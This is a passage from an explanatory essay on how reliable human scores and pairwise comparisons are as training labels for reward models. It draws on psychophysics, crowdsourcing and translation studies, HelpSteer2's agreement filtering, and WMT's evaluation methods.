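Scores also often crowd near the top of the scale. Zervas, Proserpio and Byers (2015) found in *A First Look at Online Reputation on Airbnb, Where Every Stay Is Above Average* that nearly 95% of more than 600,000 properties had an average of 4.5 or 5 stars out of 5. Hotels on the travel site TripAdvisor averaged 3.8, and properties listed on both sites were more likely to have top ratings on Airbnb, so quality alone can't explain the crowding. Guests may be reluctant to criticise a host they have met, but annotators of model responses don't face that pressure. The students in the tone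 experiment overused the middle of the scale instead. Both habits leave fewer points on the scale for telling items apart.

### Why sensitive scores are hard to keep consistent

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, applies a similar concern to training in his Arbital essay *Optimizing with comparisons*. When he imagines himself as the rater, he finds it hard to say how good an action is in isolation, because his answer depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. If the rater still tries to spread scores over the whole scale, the scores have to reflect slight differences in quality, or the system has no incentive to make small improvements. They also have to be extremely consistent, or random variation will swamp those differences.

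Suppose two responses have true qualities of 3.1 and 3.3 on a scale of 1 to 5. A perfectly consistent rater who rounds to whole numbers gives both a 3, so the improvement doesn't raise the score. A rater who uses decimals could give them different scores, but would order them correctly 95% of the time only if the noise in each score had a standard deviation below 0.09, less than a fifth of the 0.5 assumed earlier.

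The rater could make the scale more sensitive by spreading each batch of responses over all five steps. If the first batch runs from 2 to 3 in true quality, stretching it to fill the scale turns a difference of 0.2 into 0.8. If the model then improves and the next batch runs from 3 to 4, a response with a true quality of 3 gets a 1, though it would have earned a 5 in the first batch. The range effect suggests that raters may do some of this stretching unintentionally.

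A comparison avoids both problems, since the rater only has to say that the second response is better. Christiano expects comparisons to help most early in training, when every response is bad. A rater might give them all a 1 on a 1-to-5 scale, but could still pick out the least bad by comparing them.

However, comparisons aren't necessarily less noisy. With independent noise of 0.5 in each impression, a rater picks the 3.3 over the 3.1 only 61% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 50 comparisons to be right 95% of the time. Whole-number ratings with the same noise need about 45 per response. The noise helps here because it pushes the better response up to a 4 more often than the other, which raises its average. Each comparison involves reading two responses, so the two methods need about the same amount of reading.

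The advantage appears when the two impressions share errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, five comparisons are enough. Two scores given in one sitting would share errors too, although rounding would often hide the difference between the responses. Christiano's argument therefore depends on comparison being more accurate than separate scoring. His evidence is how the two tasks feel to him, not an experiment.

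### Comparisons shift too

People's comparisons can depend on the order in which they see the options. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row. The rightmost pair won 40% of the votes and the leftmost 12%. Developers can randomise the order of model responses so that this bias doesn't favour either one overall, but the bias still adds noise. Items from earlier trials can also affect comparisons. Stewart and colleagues cite a study in which people judged the relative intensity of sounds, and their answers still leaned towards the preceding item.

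Comparisons can also contradict one another. Under Thurstone's law, if A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, A should beat C about 92% of the time, assuming equal and independent noise. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone considered such checks of internal consistency important because the method's unit is subjective. Sometimes, though, C beats A, which makes the preferences intransitive, and no set of scores can reproduce them.

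Amos Tversky produced this pattern deliberately in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He offered people pairs of gambles from a series that ran from a 7-in-24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of winning $4.00. Each step added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize. People tended to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but they chose the better odds when comparing the two ends of the series. Most of his eight participants showed this pattern. The experiment shows that such cycles can occur, but it doesn't measure how common they are, because he had selected the participants using a preliminary session.

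A Bradley-Terry model can't represent a cycle. If response A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time, the loss is smallest when all three have the same score, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. Christiano proposes optimizing against the comparisons directly, as in a two-player game. In this example the solution is to produce each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

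*On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture accompanying the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists intransitivity among the problems with fitting a single score. It also says that preferences drift during labeling and depend on how the question is framed, so comparing responses doesn't remove every source of inconsistency.

Survey researchers haven't found rankings better for every purpose, either. *The Measurement of Values in Surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared rankings with ratings, using questions from the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, about desirable qualities in children. Some respondents ranked the qualities and others rated each one. Both formats put the qualities in a similar order for the sample as a whole, but they differed on how individuals' values were related. In a ranking, moving one quality up pushes another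 down, even for someone who values both highly. A comparison of two model responses has the same limitation, because the rater can't record that both are excellent or that both are useless.

### From tones to long answers

The numbers from these experiments don't apply directly to ratings of text. The students in the tone experiment heard half-second sounds that differed only in pitch, and each sound had a correct answer. Someone rating a long response can reread it but has to weigh many qualities at once.

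When people judge several attributes at once, they can tell more items apart but judge each attribute less precisely. Miller describes an experiment by Pollack and Ficks in which sounds varied in six attributes, including pitch, loudness and duration, and listeners rated all six. The ratings carried 7.2 bits in total, enough to identify about 150 different sounds. That is only 1.2 bits per attribute, or between two and three levels, compared with five or six levels when people judged pitch or loudness alone. An annotator who grades helpfulness and four other attributes together may likewise distinguish more responses overall but grade each attribute less precisely, although reading allows much more time than listening to a short sound.

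The previous item probably influences scores less when the items are text. Stewart and colleagues cite work by DeCarlo in which people relied more on long-term memory when the gaps between items were longer or when the instructions encouraged a long-term frame of reference. Long responses create such gaps, and guidelines with an example for each step of the scale might provide the frame of reference. But annotators rarely get the immediate corrections that kept the students from drifting.

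The range effect is harder to avoid because the range of responses changes whenever the model improves. Raters who have grown used to better responses may give a 3 to one they would once have given a 4. A reward model trained on batches from before and after the improvement would then be trained on different ratings for responses of the same quality. Standardising the ratings within each batch would fix this only if the batches were equally good.

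## Experiments in which people both scored and compared

The calculations based on offsets and noise did not establish how often people get a direct comparison wrong. Researchers can measure this by having people both score and compare the same items. Five experiments did this with material ranging from piano notes to answers written by a language model, and their results differ on how much comparing helps.

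### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. For each task they paid 100 people 20 cents each and randomly assigned them to one of two versions. In one version, people typed a number for every item, and in the other, they saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number.

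Five of the tasks had correct answers, such as the distance between two American cities or the number of misspelled words in a paragraph. In the other two, which were closer to rating model responses, people judged advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance, and image-search results for their relevance to the query "Internet".

To compare the two versions fairly, Shah and colleagues turned the numbers into orderings by checking which of two consecutive items a person had scored higher. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the error for those tasks is how often people disagreed with one another.

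| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
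| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task, but the size of the advantage varied a lot. For city distances, orderings taken from people's scores were barely better than random guessing. For taglines, the task most like rating a written response, the two formats were only two points apart, which could well be due to chance with about 50 people in each version.

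### Why converted scores can be worse than comparisons

Shah and colleagues conclude from this result that people don't compare two items by privately scoring each one and then checking which score is higher. If they did, a comparison couldn't contain any information missing from the scores, which show both which item is better and by how much. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory which says that processing data can't add information to it. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), a later version of the same work, points out that applying this argument to people's answers assumes that scores and comparisons have the same kind of random error.

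The remaining explanations for the gap are ties and the noise in each person's answers. Rater offsets can't explain it, because both scores in each converted pair came from the same person. Differences in scale width can't explain it either, because stretching a person's scores doesn't change their order.

We can estimate how much noise comparing removed if we assume that all the pairs of piano notes were equally far apart. The 31% error rate for scoring means that the noise in the difference between two scores was about twice the true gap. The 20% error rate for comparing means that the noise was about 1.2 times the gap, or roughly 40% lower. If the errors in the two impressions were independent when people scored, Thurstone's law implies that they had a correlation of about 0.65 when people compared.

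### The noise threshold

Fewer errors per answer don't guarantee better estimates, because a comparison records only the direction of a difference. Shah and colleagues therefore asked how much less noisy comparisons have to be. Suppose a project estimates the quality of d items from n judgments. If it collects n/d scores per item, each with noise of standard deviation σ_c, the average score of an item has a mean squared error of

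dσ_c² / n

For comparisons, they use Thurstone's model, with noise of standard deviation σ_o in the perceived difference. If the project compares every pair equally often, the error of the best possible method in the worst case lies between

0.0008κ · dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o² / n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), and B is the furthest that any item's quality can lie from the average. The numbers of items and judgments enter all these expressions in the same way. Once n is large enough for the theorem to apply, the better format therefore depends on the noise and the spread of quality, and not on the size of the project.

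The bounds are too loose to give a practical threshold. Since κ can't exceed 1/4, comparisons are guaranteed to do better only if σ_c is at least about nine times σ_o. Scores are guaranteed to do better only if σ_c is below about 1.4% of σ_o.

We can calculate the threshold more precisely for a large set of items of nearly equal quality. Each comparison then provides 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the noisy difference behind it, but that information is about two items. For equal numbers of judgments, comparisons give the lower error when σ_o is below about 1.13σ_c. If the two impressions in a comparison have independent errors, each as large as the error in a score, σ_o is 1.41σ_c and scores give the lower error. Comparisons become more accurate than scores once the correlation between the errors exceeds about 0.36. Differences in raters' offsets also favor comparisons, because they add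 to σ_c but not to σ_o.

Shah and colleagues also tested the formats on the three tasks where they could estimate every item's true value. They repeatedly drew five people from each group, estimated the values from their answers and rescaled them to run from −1 to 1. For city distances, the mean squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 with comparisons and 0.350 with scores, a difference much smaller than the variation between draws.

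Comparisons produced a more accurate order than scores in all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the correct order, 0 for a random one and −1 for the reverse. For spelling, tau was 0.277 with comparisons and 0.129 with scores. For distances it was 0.547 and 0.085, and for piano notes it was 0.513 and 0.304.

### Students judging translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, found much less difference between the formats. They looked into this because an earlier attempt to improve a translation system, using about 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of an online shop, had disappointing results, and the researchers involved suspected that the ratings were unreliable.

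For the new experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues translated German sentences from TED talks into English with two systems and chose 400 sentences for which the two translations differed most in quality on an automatic measure. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale. Another 14 students saw the two translations of each sentence side by side and chose the better one or "no preference". The researchers repeated a quarter of the items to also check whether each person answered consistently. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

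| Labels | Between raters | Same rater, second time |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point scores | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Five-point scores, standardised for each rater | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Comparisons | 0.239 | 0.509 |
| Standardised scores, 8 most consistent raters | 0.506 | 0.553 |
| Comparisons, 5 most consistent raters | 0.391 | 0.726 |

The students agreed with one another about equally well whether they scored or compared. Standardising the scores raised agreement from 0.231 to 0.282, a statistically significant improvement, so the students had been using different parts of the scale. The remaining difference between standardised scores and comparisons was not significant.

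People were more consistent with themselves when they compared (0.509) than when they scored (0.401). Standardising the scores doesn't change the 0.401 because it shifts and stretches both of a person's answers in the same way. With so few raters, this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.16). The means and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.26 for the difference, so the data fit anything from no advantage for comparing to a large one.

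People who are more consistent with themselves needn't agree more with each other, since they can be consistent in different ways. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that comparisons can't be standardised as ratings can, so individual biases can reduce agreement between raters more. The students found comparing only slightly easier than rating, scoring it 5.7 on average against 4.8, on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy). Those who rated had trouble weighing different kinds of errors against each other, while those who compared had trouble when the two translations were similar or equally bad.

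Dropping inconsistent raters raised agreement most for the scores. Among the eight people who best reproduced their own scores, alpha between raters was 0.506, compared with 0.391 among the five most consistent people in the other group. The figures suggest that much of the disagreement in five-point scores came from a few careless or uncertain people. They don't show that scores are better, because the researchers used different cutoffs for the two groups and chose them after seeing the data.

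### Which translation labels trained the better reward model

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a reward model on each kind of label, using the same neural network. The first learned by regression on the standardised ratings, averaged across raters. The second used the Bradley-Terry loss on the share of people who preferred each translation. Because 800 translations are very few for training, most of the training batches came from 90,000 other translations with automatically computed scores.

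The models scored 1,314 new translations, and these scores were compared with the number of edits needed to turn each translation into a reference version. Better translations need fewer edits, so a good model's scores should have a strongly negative correlation with the number of edits. The correlation was −0.219 for the regression model and −0.131 for the Bradley-Terry model.

Unreliable human comparisons don't explain this gap. When the researchers replaced the human labels with labels computed from an automatic quality measure, regression reached −0.257 and Bradley-Terry stayed at −0.131. They suspect that the models, especially the Bradley-Terry ones, overfitted the small dataset. The test may also have favored regression, because it ranked translations of different sentences against one another, and comparisons between translations of the same sentence don't determine each sentence's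 score level.

Regression also did better when the two models were used to train a translation system with reinforcement learning. The system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the regression model and to 27.8 with the Bradley-Terry model. With labels computed from the automatic measure, the scores were almost the same, at 28.2 and 27.8 respectively.

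### Ratings and choices for chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, used material much closer to the data that reward models learn from. They collected 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model, and hired 26 workers on Mechanical Turk. Thirteen rated the 1,000 answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and the other thirteen chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. Both groups were told to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness.

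Four people labeled each item, and the researchers combined the labels of three of them. In 40.6% of pairs, people chose the answer with the higher rating, or both formats gave a tie. Most of the mismatches in the other 60% or so aren't contradictions, according to the breakdown by Bansal and colleagues, although they stress that these pairs can yield contradictory preferences depending on the format.

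| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| First rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Second rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs (7.8% + 6.4%). In another 45.0%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. When both gave a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time.

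Some of the matches would have happened by chance. Ratings gave a tie in 40.8% of pairs and comparisons in 30.9%, so both would give a tie by chance in 0.408 × 0.309, or 12.6%, of pairs. Adding the corresponding products for the other two outcomes brings chance agreement to about 33%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.406 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or only about 0.11.

But different people had rated and compared the answers, so this figure includes ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also measured that disagreement by checking one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one of the two labels was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. With the same half credit, agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63.1% (40.6% + 45.0% / 2), about the same as between one person's comparisons and other people's. The 62.7% benchmark is a little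 lenient, since two labels each combined from three people should agree more often than one combined label and one person's noisier label.

Ties were common partly because the ratings clustered near the top of the scale. About 80% of answers scored above 4, and many received the maximum of 7. Mismatches tended to involve answers that were closer in quality. The two ratings differed by 1.58 points on average when both formats produced the same winner, and by 1.28 when they produced opposite winners.

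The format seemed to change what people paid attention to. In one example, the task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question that met a long list of requirements, and neither answer met them all. The people who rated the answers checked them against the requirements and gave combined scores of 4 and 2. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the one that scored 2, one because it made more sense and the other because it was less boring.

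In another test, people saw two answers together but rated each one separately from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, these ratings ranked the answers differently from ratings given one at a time, again counting ties as mismatches. So asking for numbers in both cases didn't make the labels more consistent.

### A reward model for each format

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of label. They had too few human labels for this, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo as the rater. It produced 24,600 ratings for a regression model and 46,500 comparisons for a Bradley-Terry model, which didn't use the ties. GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and comparisons matched in 42% of cases, about as often as people's.

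For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in both formats. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the win rate of a randomly chosen Alpaca answer.

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
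|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating them | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Each reward model came out ahead when people evaluated answers in the format it was trained on. The comparison-trained model led by 5.9 points when people compared answers, and the ratings-trained model led by 0.7 points when they rated them. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

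The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the answers. In one such check, the researchers built both reward models on a different language model, RoBERTa-Large. The ratings-trained model won 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers, and the comparison-trained model won 47.3% to 43.9% when it compared them.

To separate the effect of the labels from that of the loss, they also converted the ratings into pairs and trained a model on them with the Bradley-Terry loss. This model still did better than the comparison-trained one when evaluated by rating (46% to 42.0%) and worse when evaluated by comparison (45% to 47.3%). So the pattern came from the labels, not from the choice between squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss. In these checks, though, GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so the results may largely reflect how it behaves in each format.

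A developer therefore can't determine which labels are better by testing which reward model produces answers that people prefer in a comparison. That test may favor training on comparisons for reasons unrelated to consistency.

### Experts who did both

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, recruited 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting and assigned five to each of three genres. Each specialist rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed.

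The experts could look at reference paintings for each score level whenever they liked, but they used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Some of this variation may come from differences between the genres, since each expert rated only one genre.

To measure agreement, Zhao and colleagues ranked the 50 paintings for each expert, either by score or by an Elo rating, as used in chess, calculated from the expert's comparisons. They calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparisons produced more agreement in 14 of the 15 combinations of genre and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

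This test favored comparisons, because each expert saw a painting in about 24 comparisons but scored it only once. A fairer test uses single judgments. The researchers turned each expert's scores into orderings for the same 612 pairs and calculated Krippendorff's alpha for both sets of labels. Alpha was 0.373 for comparisons and 0.309 for scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared, but their scores gave the same outcome for only 28.7%.

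The order of the tasks may have contributed to the difference, because all the experts scored first and so already knew the paintings when they compared them. Ties may have contributed too. Even an expert who spreads 50 paintings evenly over five levels gives ten paintings the same score at each level, and one who mostly uses 1 and 5 creates far more ties.

The experts' comparisons also contained few of the cycles that Tversky produced with his gambles. Depending on the expert, preferences were intransitive in between 0.1% and 4.5% of sets of three paintings. When experts saw the same pair again, they gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time.

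The experts spent 108 hours in total on comparing to get this consistency, but only about 7 on scoring. One expert's comparisons gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' scores correlated at 0.910 with the ranking from all five experts' scores. At the average pace, three experts needed about 1.4 hours in total to score their paintings, and one expert needed about 7 hours to compare them. Each format had its own reference ranking, so these correlations measure stability and not accuracy. But the results show that adding raters can produce a stable ranking in less total time than switching to comparisons.

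Zhao and colleagues don't recommend dropping scores, because comparisons alone can't show whether a painting deserves a 2 or a 4. They used a few paintings whose scores the experts closely agreed on to fix the scale, and used the comparisons to determine the order. They estimated the final scores with both Elo and an extension of Bradley-Terry that allows ties. The two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale when these paintings fixed the scale, and by 0.28 when they didn't.

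### A small test with image captions

For *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how well captions described images. Each person rated ten captions from 1 to 5 and answered ten questions about which of two captions better matched its own image. The correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.654, or 0.613 for the rank order. On the comparison questions, two people gave the same answer 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85.

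These numbers measure different things, and most of the comparisons were easy, so the numbers may exaggerate how much more reliable comparing is than scoring. In at least eight of the ten questions, the two captions' average ratings in the original dataset differed by 1.9 points or more, and almost anyone would get such pairs right. The agreement figures imply that only two of the 80 answers went against the dataset.

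The study lists every person's ratings, so we can check how well they order pairs as easy as those in the comparisons. Among the ten rated captions, 14 pairs differ by at least 1.9 points in the dataset. The eight people's ratings put these pairs in the right order 93% of the time, tied them 4% and reversed them 3%. The comparisons were right about 97% of the time, so they were still more accurate, but the gap is much smaller than in the headline figures.

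Minni and colleagues also trained a regression model and a comparison-based model on a dataset of 15,646 captions with human ratings. The regression model was slightly better at ranking new captions, with a Kendall's tau of 0.811 against 0.800. The researchers derived the comparison-based model's training pairs from the average ratings, so this result shows how much changing the format reduces ranking accuracy when the underlying judgments are the same. It doesn't test the quality of people's direct comparisons.

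### Agreement once scores are standardised

People used the scale differently in the experiments on translations and paintings, and standardising or ranking each person's scores removes much of that difference. Results vary on whether comparisons still have an advantage after this adjustment. Among the students judging translations, alpha was higher for standardised scores (0.282) than for comparisons (0.239). Among the painting experts, it was higher for comparisons (0.373) than for scores turned into orderings (0.309). Comparisons also did better than scores turned into orderings in all seven tasks on Mechanical Turk.

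One likely reason is that the translation study measured agreement about different things in the two formats. The students who rated could agree that both translations of one sentence were bad and both translations of another were good. Such agreement raises alpha for ratings but not for comparisons, because each comparison was between two translations of the same sentence.

Suppose, for illustration, that quality has a variance of 1 between sentences and 0.25 between translations of the same sentence, and that each rating has noise with a variance of 2.5. Two people's ratings would then have a correlation of 1.25 / 3.75, or 0.33. The difference between each person's ratings for two translations of the same sentence would have a correlation of only 0.5 / 5.5, or 0.09. Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately chose pairs that differed in quality, which would make the drop smaller. But a reward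 model that picks among responses to one prompt depends on agreement about these differences, which alpha for individual ratings doesn't measure.

The two alphas in the translation study also weight disagreements differently, so they are hard to compare directly. The painting study avoided both problems by converting scores and comparisons to the same form for the same pairs. It therefore gives stronger evidence that comparisons keep an advantage, although the fixed order of its tasks weakens that evidence.

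The remaining advantage of comparison is modest, and neither format produced high agreement on subjective material. Even specialists who had already studied the paintings reached an alpha of only 0.373, which is closer to chance (0) than to perfect agreement (1). The largest gains came from tasks such as judging city distances, where people may have a good sense of which distance is greater but little idea of the number.

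None of the five experiments had the same people both score and compare language-model responses. Bansal and colleagues used such responses but assigned scoring and comparing to separate groups of raters. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the same raters did both tasks, but they judged paintings. To find out whether standardised scores are as reliable as comparisons for training reward models, researchers would need to have the same people score and compare language-model responses, vary which task comes first, and measure agreement on the same pairs of responses in both formats.

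## Agreement records from large annotation projects

In an NVIDIA project, the same annotators rated two language-model responses to each prompt and then said which one they preferred. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA collected the ratings, and Wang and colleagues later released the preferences as HelpSteer2-Preference. The project wasn't a designed experiment, since annotators always rated first and the researchers discarded many of the labels before measuring the agreement figures that people usually quote.

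### How HelpSteer2 collected its labels

About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes. At least three people rated every response, and two more were added if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, which implies that about a fifth of the tasks went to five people. Each annotator rated the two responses to a prompt one after the other. Wang and colleagues had found in early tests that this gave better-calibrated scores, because an annotator who thinks one response is much better then has to score it much higher.

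Annotators recorded their preference by choosing one of seven options. Six ran from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3). Wang and colleagues left out a tie option to make annotators look harder at small differences. The seventh option was for pairs in which neither response was valid.

Agreement on the ratings, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, rose a lot over the project.

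| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | Released data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

The researchers improved the process by clarifying the guidelines and filtering the annotations. The clarifications covered awkward cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. When a response had more than three ratings, the researchers kept only the three closest, and the vendor, Scale AI, removed the work of annotators who often disagreed with others. For the released data, the researchers then dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which the helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than 2 points. In all, the researchers and the vendor excluded about half of the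 annotations.

Nearly every response was coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so there was little real variation to agree on. The low kappa for coherence therefore doesn't mean that annotators were careless. Based on the kappas and the spread of the scores, two annotators typically differed by a little under one point on both coherence and helpfulness.

The preferences went through similar cleaning. Raw kappa was 0.489. Keeping the three closest labels per task and dropping the 10% of tasks where those three spanned more than 2 points raised it to 0.843. Averaging the three labels and rounding gave zero in 22% of samples, and dropping those raised kappa to 0.878. That left 7,118 pairs, about two-thirds of the 10,681 in HelpSteer2.

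### How much agreement the filtering creates

A rule that discards disagreement raises kappa even if the labels contain no information. If three people label every task at random, with each option equally likely, their expected kappa is zero. The next table shows what kappa becomes when only the tasks where the three labels span at most 2 points are kept, using the numeric codes above, alongside the project's figures.

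| Labels that remain | Kappa, random labels | Share kept, random labels | Kappa reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings spanning at most 2 points | 0.50 | 52% | 0.791 |
| Preferences spanning at most 2 points | 0.83 | 28% | 0.843 |
| The same, without averages that round to zero | 0.86 | 25% | 0.878 |

After the same filtering, random labels reach almost as high a kappa as the real preferences. The 2-point limit is stricter for preferences because their scale runs from −3 to 3, while the rating scale runs only from 0 to 4. Three preferences within 2 points of each other nearly always favor the same response. Dropping the zeros then removes the middle of the scale, which spreads out the remaining labels and raises kappa again.

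NVIDIA's annotators failed the 2-point rule on about a tenth of tasks, while random labelers would have failed it on most, so the annotators clearly weren't guessing. But a kappa of 0.878 is weak evidence of reliability when random labels could produce 0.86. Wang and colleagues call the preference agreement stronger than the 0.791 for helpfulness, but the two filters differ too much for a meaningful comparison.

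The raw 0.489 is a better guide to what to expect from one annotator on an ordinary task. The closest figure for ratings is the 0.465 from the initial collection, although the preference figure may come from a later stage. These figures suggest that annotators agreed about equally well in both formats before anyone cleaned the data.

Averaging, unlike filtering, does make a label more reliable. If single labels have a reliability of κ, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average of k labels as

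kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ)

With κ = 0.489, the average of three preferences has a reliability of 0.74, which is a fair estimate of label reliability for unfiltered tasks.

OpenAI's early projects reported similar agreement on comparisons. The InstructGPT paper gives 72.6% for the labelers who produced the model's training data and 77.3% for a second group who produced none of it. It also cites 73% for the researchers on OpenAI's 2020 summarization project, led by Nisan Stiennon. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to unweighted kappas of about 0.45 to 0.55. Because of the difference in weighting, they aren't directly comparable with 0.489, but all three are well below 0.8.

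### Preferences between responses with equal ratings

Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The filtering also makes this weaker evidence that comparisons capture differences that ratings miss.

When three preferences span at most 2 points, a split between the two responses can only consist of −1s and 1s, and its average rounds to zero. So if the overall preference on a task isn't zero, all three of the retained annotators chose the same side. Suppose the two responses are truly equal and each annotator picks one of the two "slightly better" options by tossing a coin. Three annotators all pick the same side 25% of the time. Among five annotators, at least three always pick the same side, and the procedure keeps exactly those three. If a fifth of tasks had five annotators and the rest had three, coin tosses would give a consistent preference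 in

0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%

of equal pairs. The observed 45.5% is only a little higher. The mix of three and five annotators may have been different for equal pairs, so the 40% is rough.

Rounding may account for some of the rest. If the team averaged and rounded the ratings as it did the preferences, a response rated 3, 3 and 2 (average 2.67) and one rated 3, 3 and 4 (average 3.33) would both end up with a 3. A preference for the second response would then reflect only a difference already present in the original ratings.

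Across all pairs, the difference in helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the overall preference. When annotators strongly preferred one response, its helpfulness score was 3 or 4 points higher in 93.4% of cases. This agreement is far closer than what Bansal and colleagues found between one group's ratings and another group's comparisons.

Giving both judgments in one sitting probably inflates the 0.90 correlation. An annotator who misread a response would carry the mistake into both labels, and most people would avoid preferring a response they had just rated lower. Suppose separate groups had done the rating and the comparing, with three people per task in each group, and both formats measured exactly the same quality. If single labels in each format had a reliability of 0.489, the expected correlation between the two sets of averages would be at most 0.74. With the filtered figure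 of 0.843, the maximum would be 0.94. The observed correlation is therefore partly due to the filtering, the shared sitting or both.

Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They also rated the second response higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first higher in 33.9%. One judgment may have influenced the other, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. A better test of that influence would correlate one annotator's ratings with a different annotator's preferences on the same task.

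### How machine translation moved from ranking to scores

Machine translation researchers moved in the opposite direction from reward model builders. WMT, a yearly conference, runs a contest in which people evaluate competing systems. As late as 2016, it asked them to rank several translations of the same text.

A ranking doesn't show whether even the best translation is any good. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) note in *Contrastive ESA* that a system can also look worse than it is if it happens to be compared with strong systems more often than others are. Unless every pair of systems is compared equally often, organisers need a statistical model to estimate each system's ability, and the model's output is harder to interpret than an average score. Showing all the systems' translations together also becomes impractical when the texts are whole documents.

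WMT moved to direct assessment, in which an annotator sees one translation and gives it a single score. The organisers standardised each annotator's scores before averaging them, which corrected for strict and lenient annotators. But a single score still doesn't record what the annotator objected to, and Zouhar and colleagues describe scores given in isolation as noisy.

Later methods make annotators look for errors first. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes the two that WMT has relied on most. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators skip the categories and use the marks to guide their own score from 0 to 100. ESA gives up some of MQM's detail to reduce the cost. By 2025 it was the standard method. *Findings of the WMT25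 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used it for all but two of the human-evaluated language pairs.

WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the largest changes in its latest campaign, and named the method as contrastive ESA in its description of a related task. Annotators see several translations of a document side by side but still give each one its own score. The organisers are due to present the results in November 2026.

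### Scoring several translations side by side

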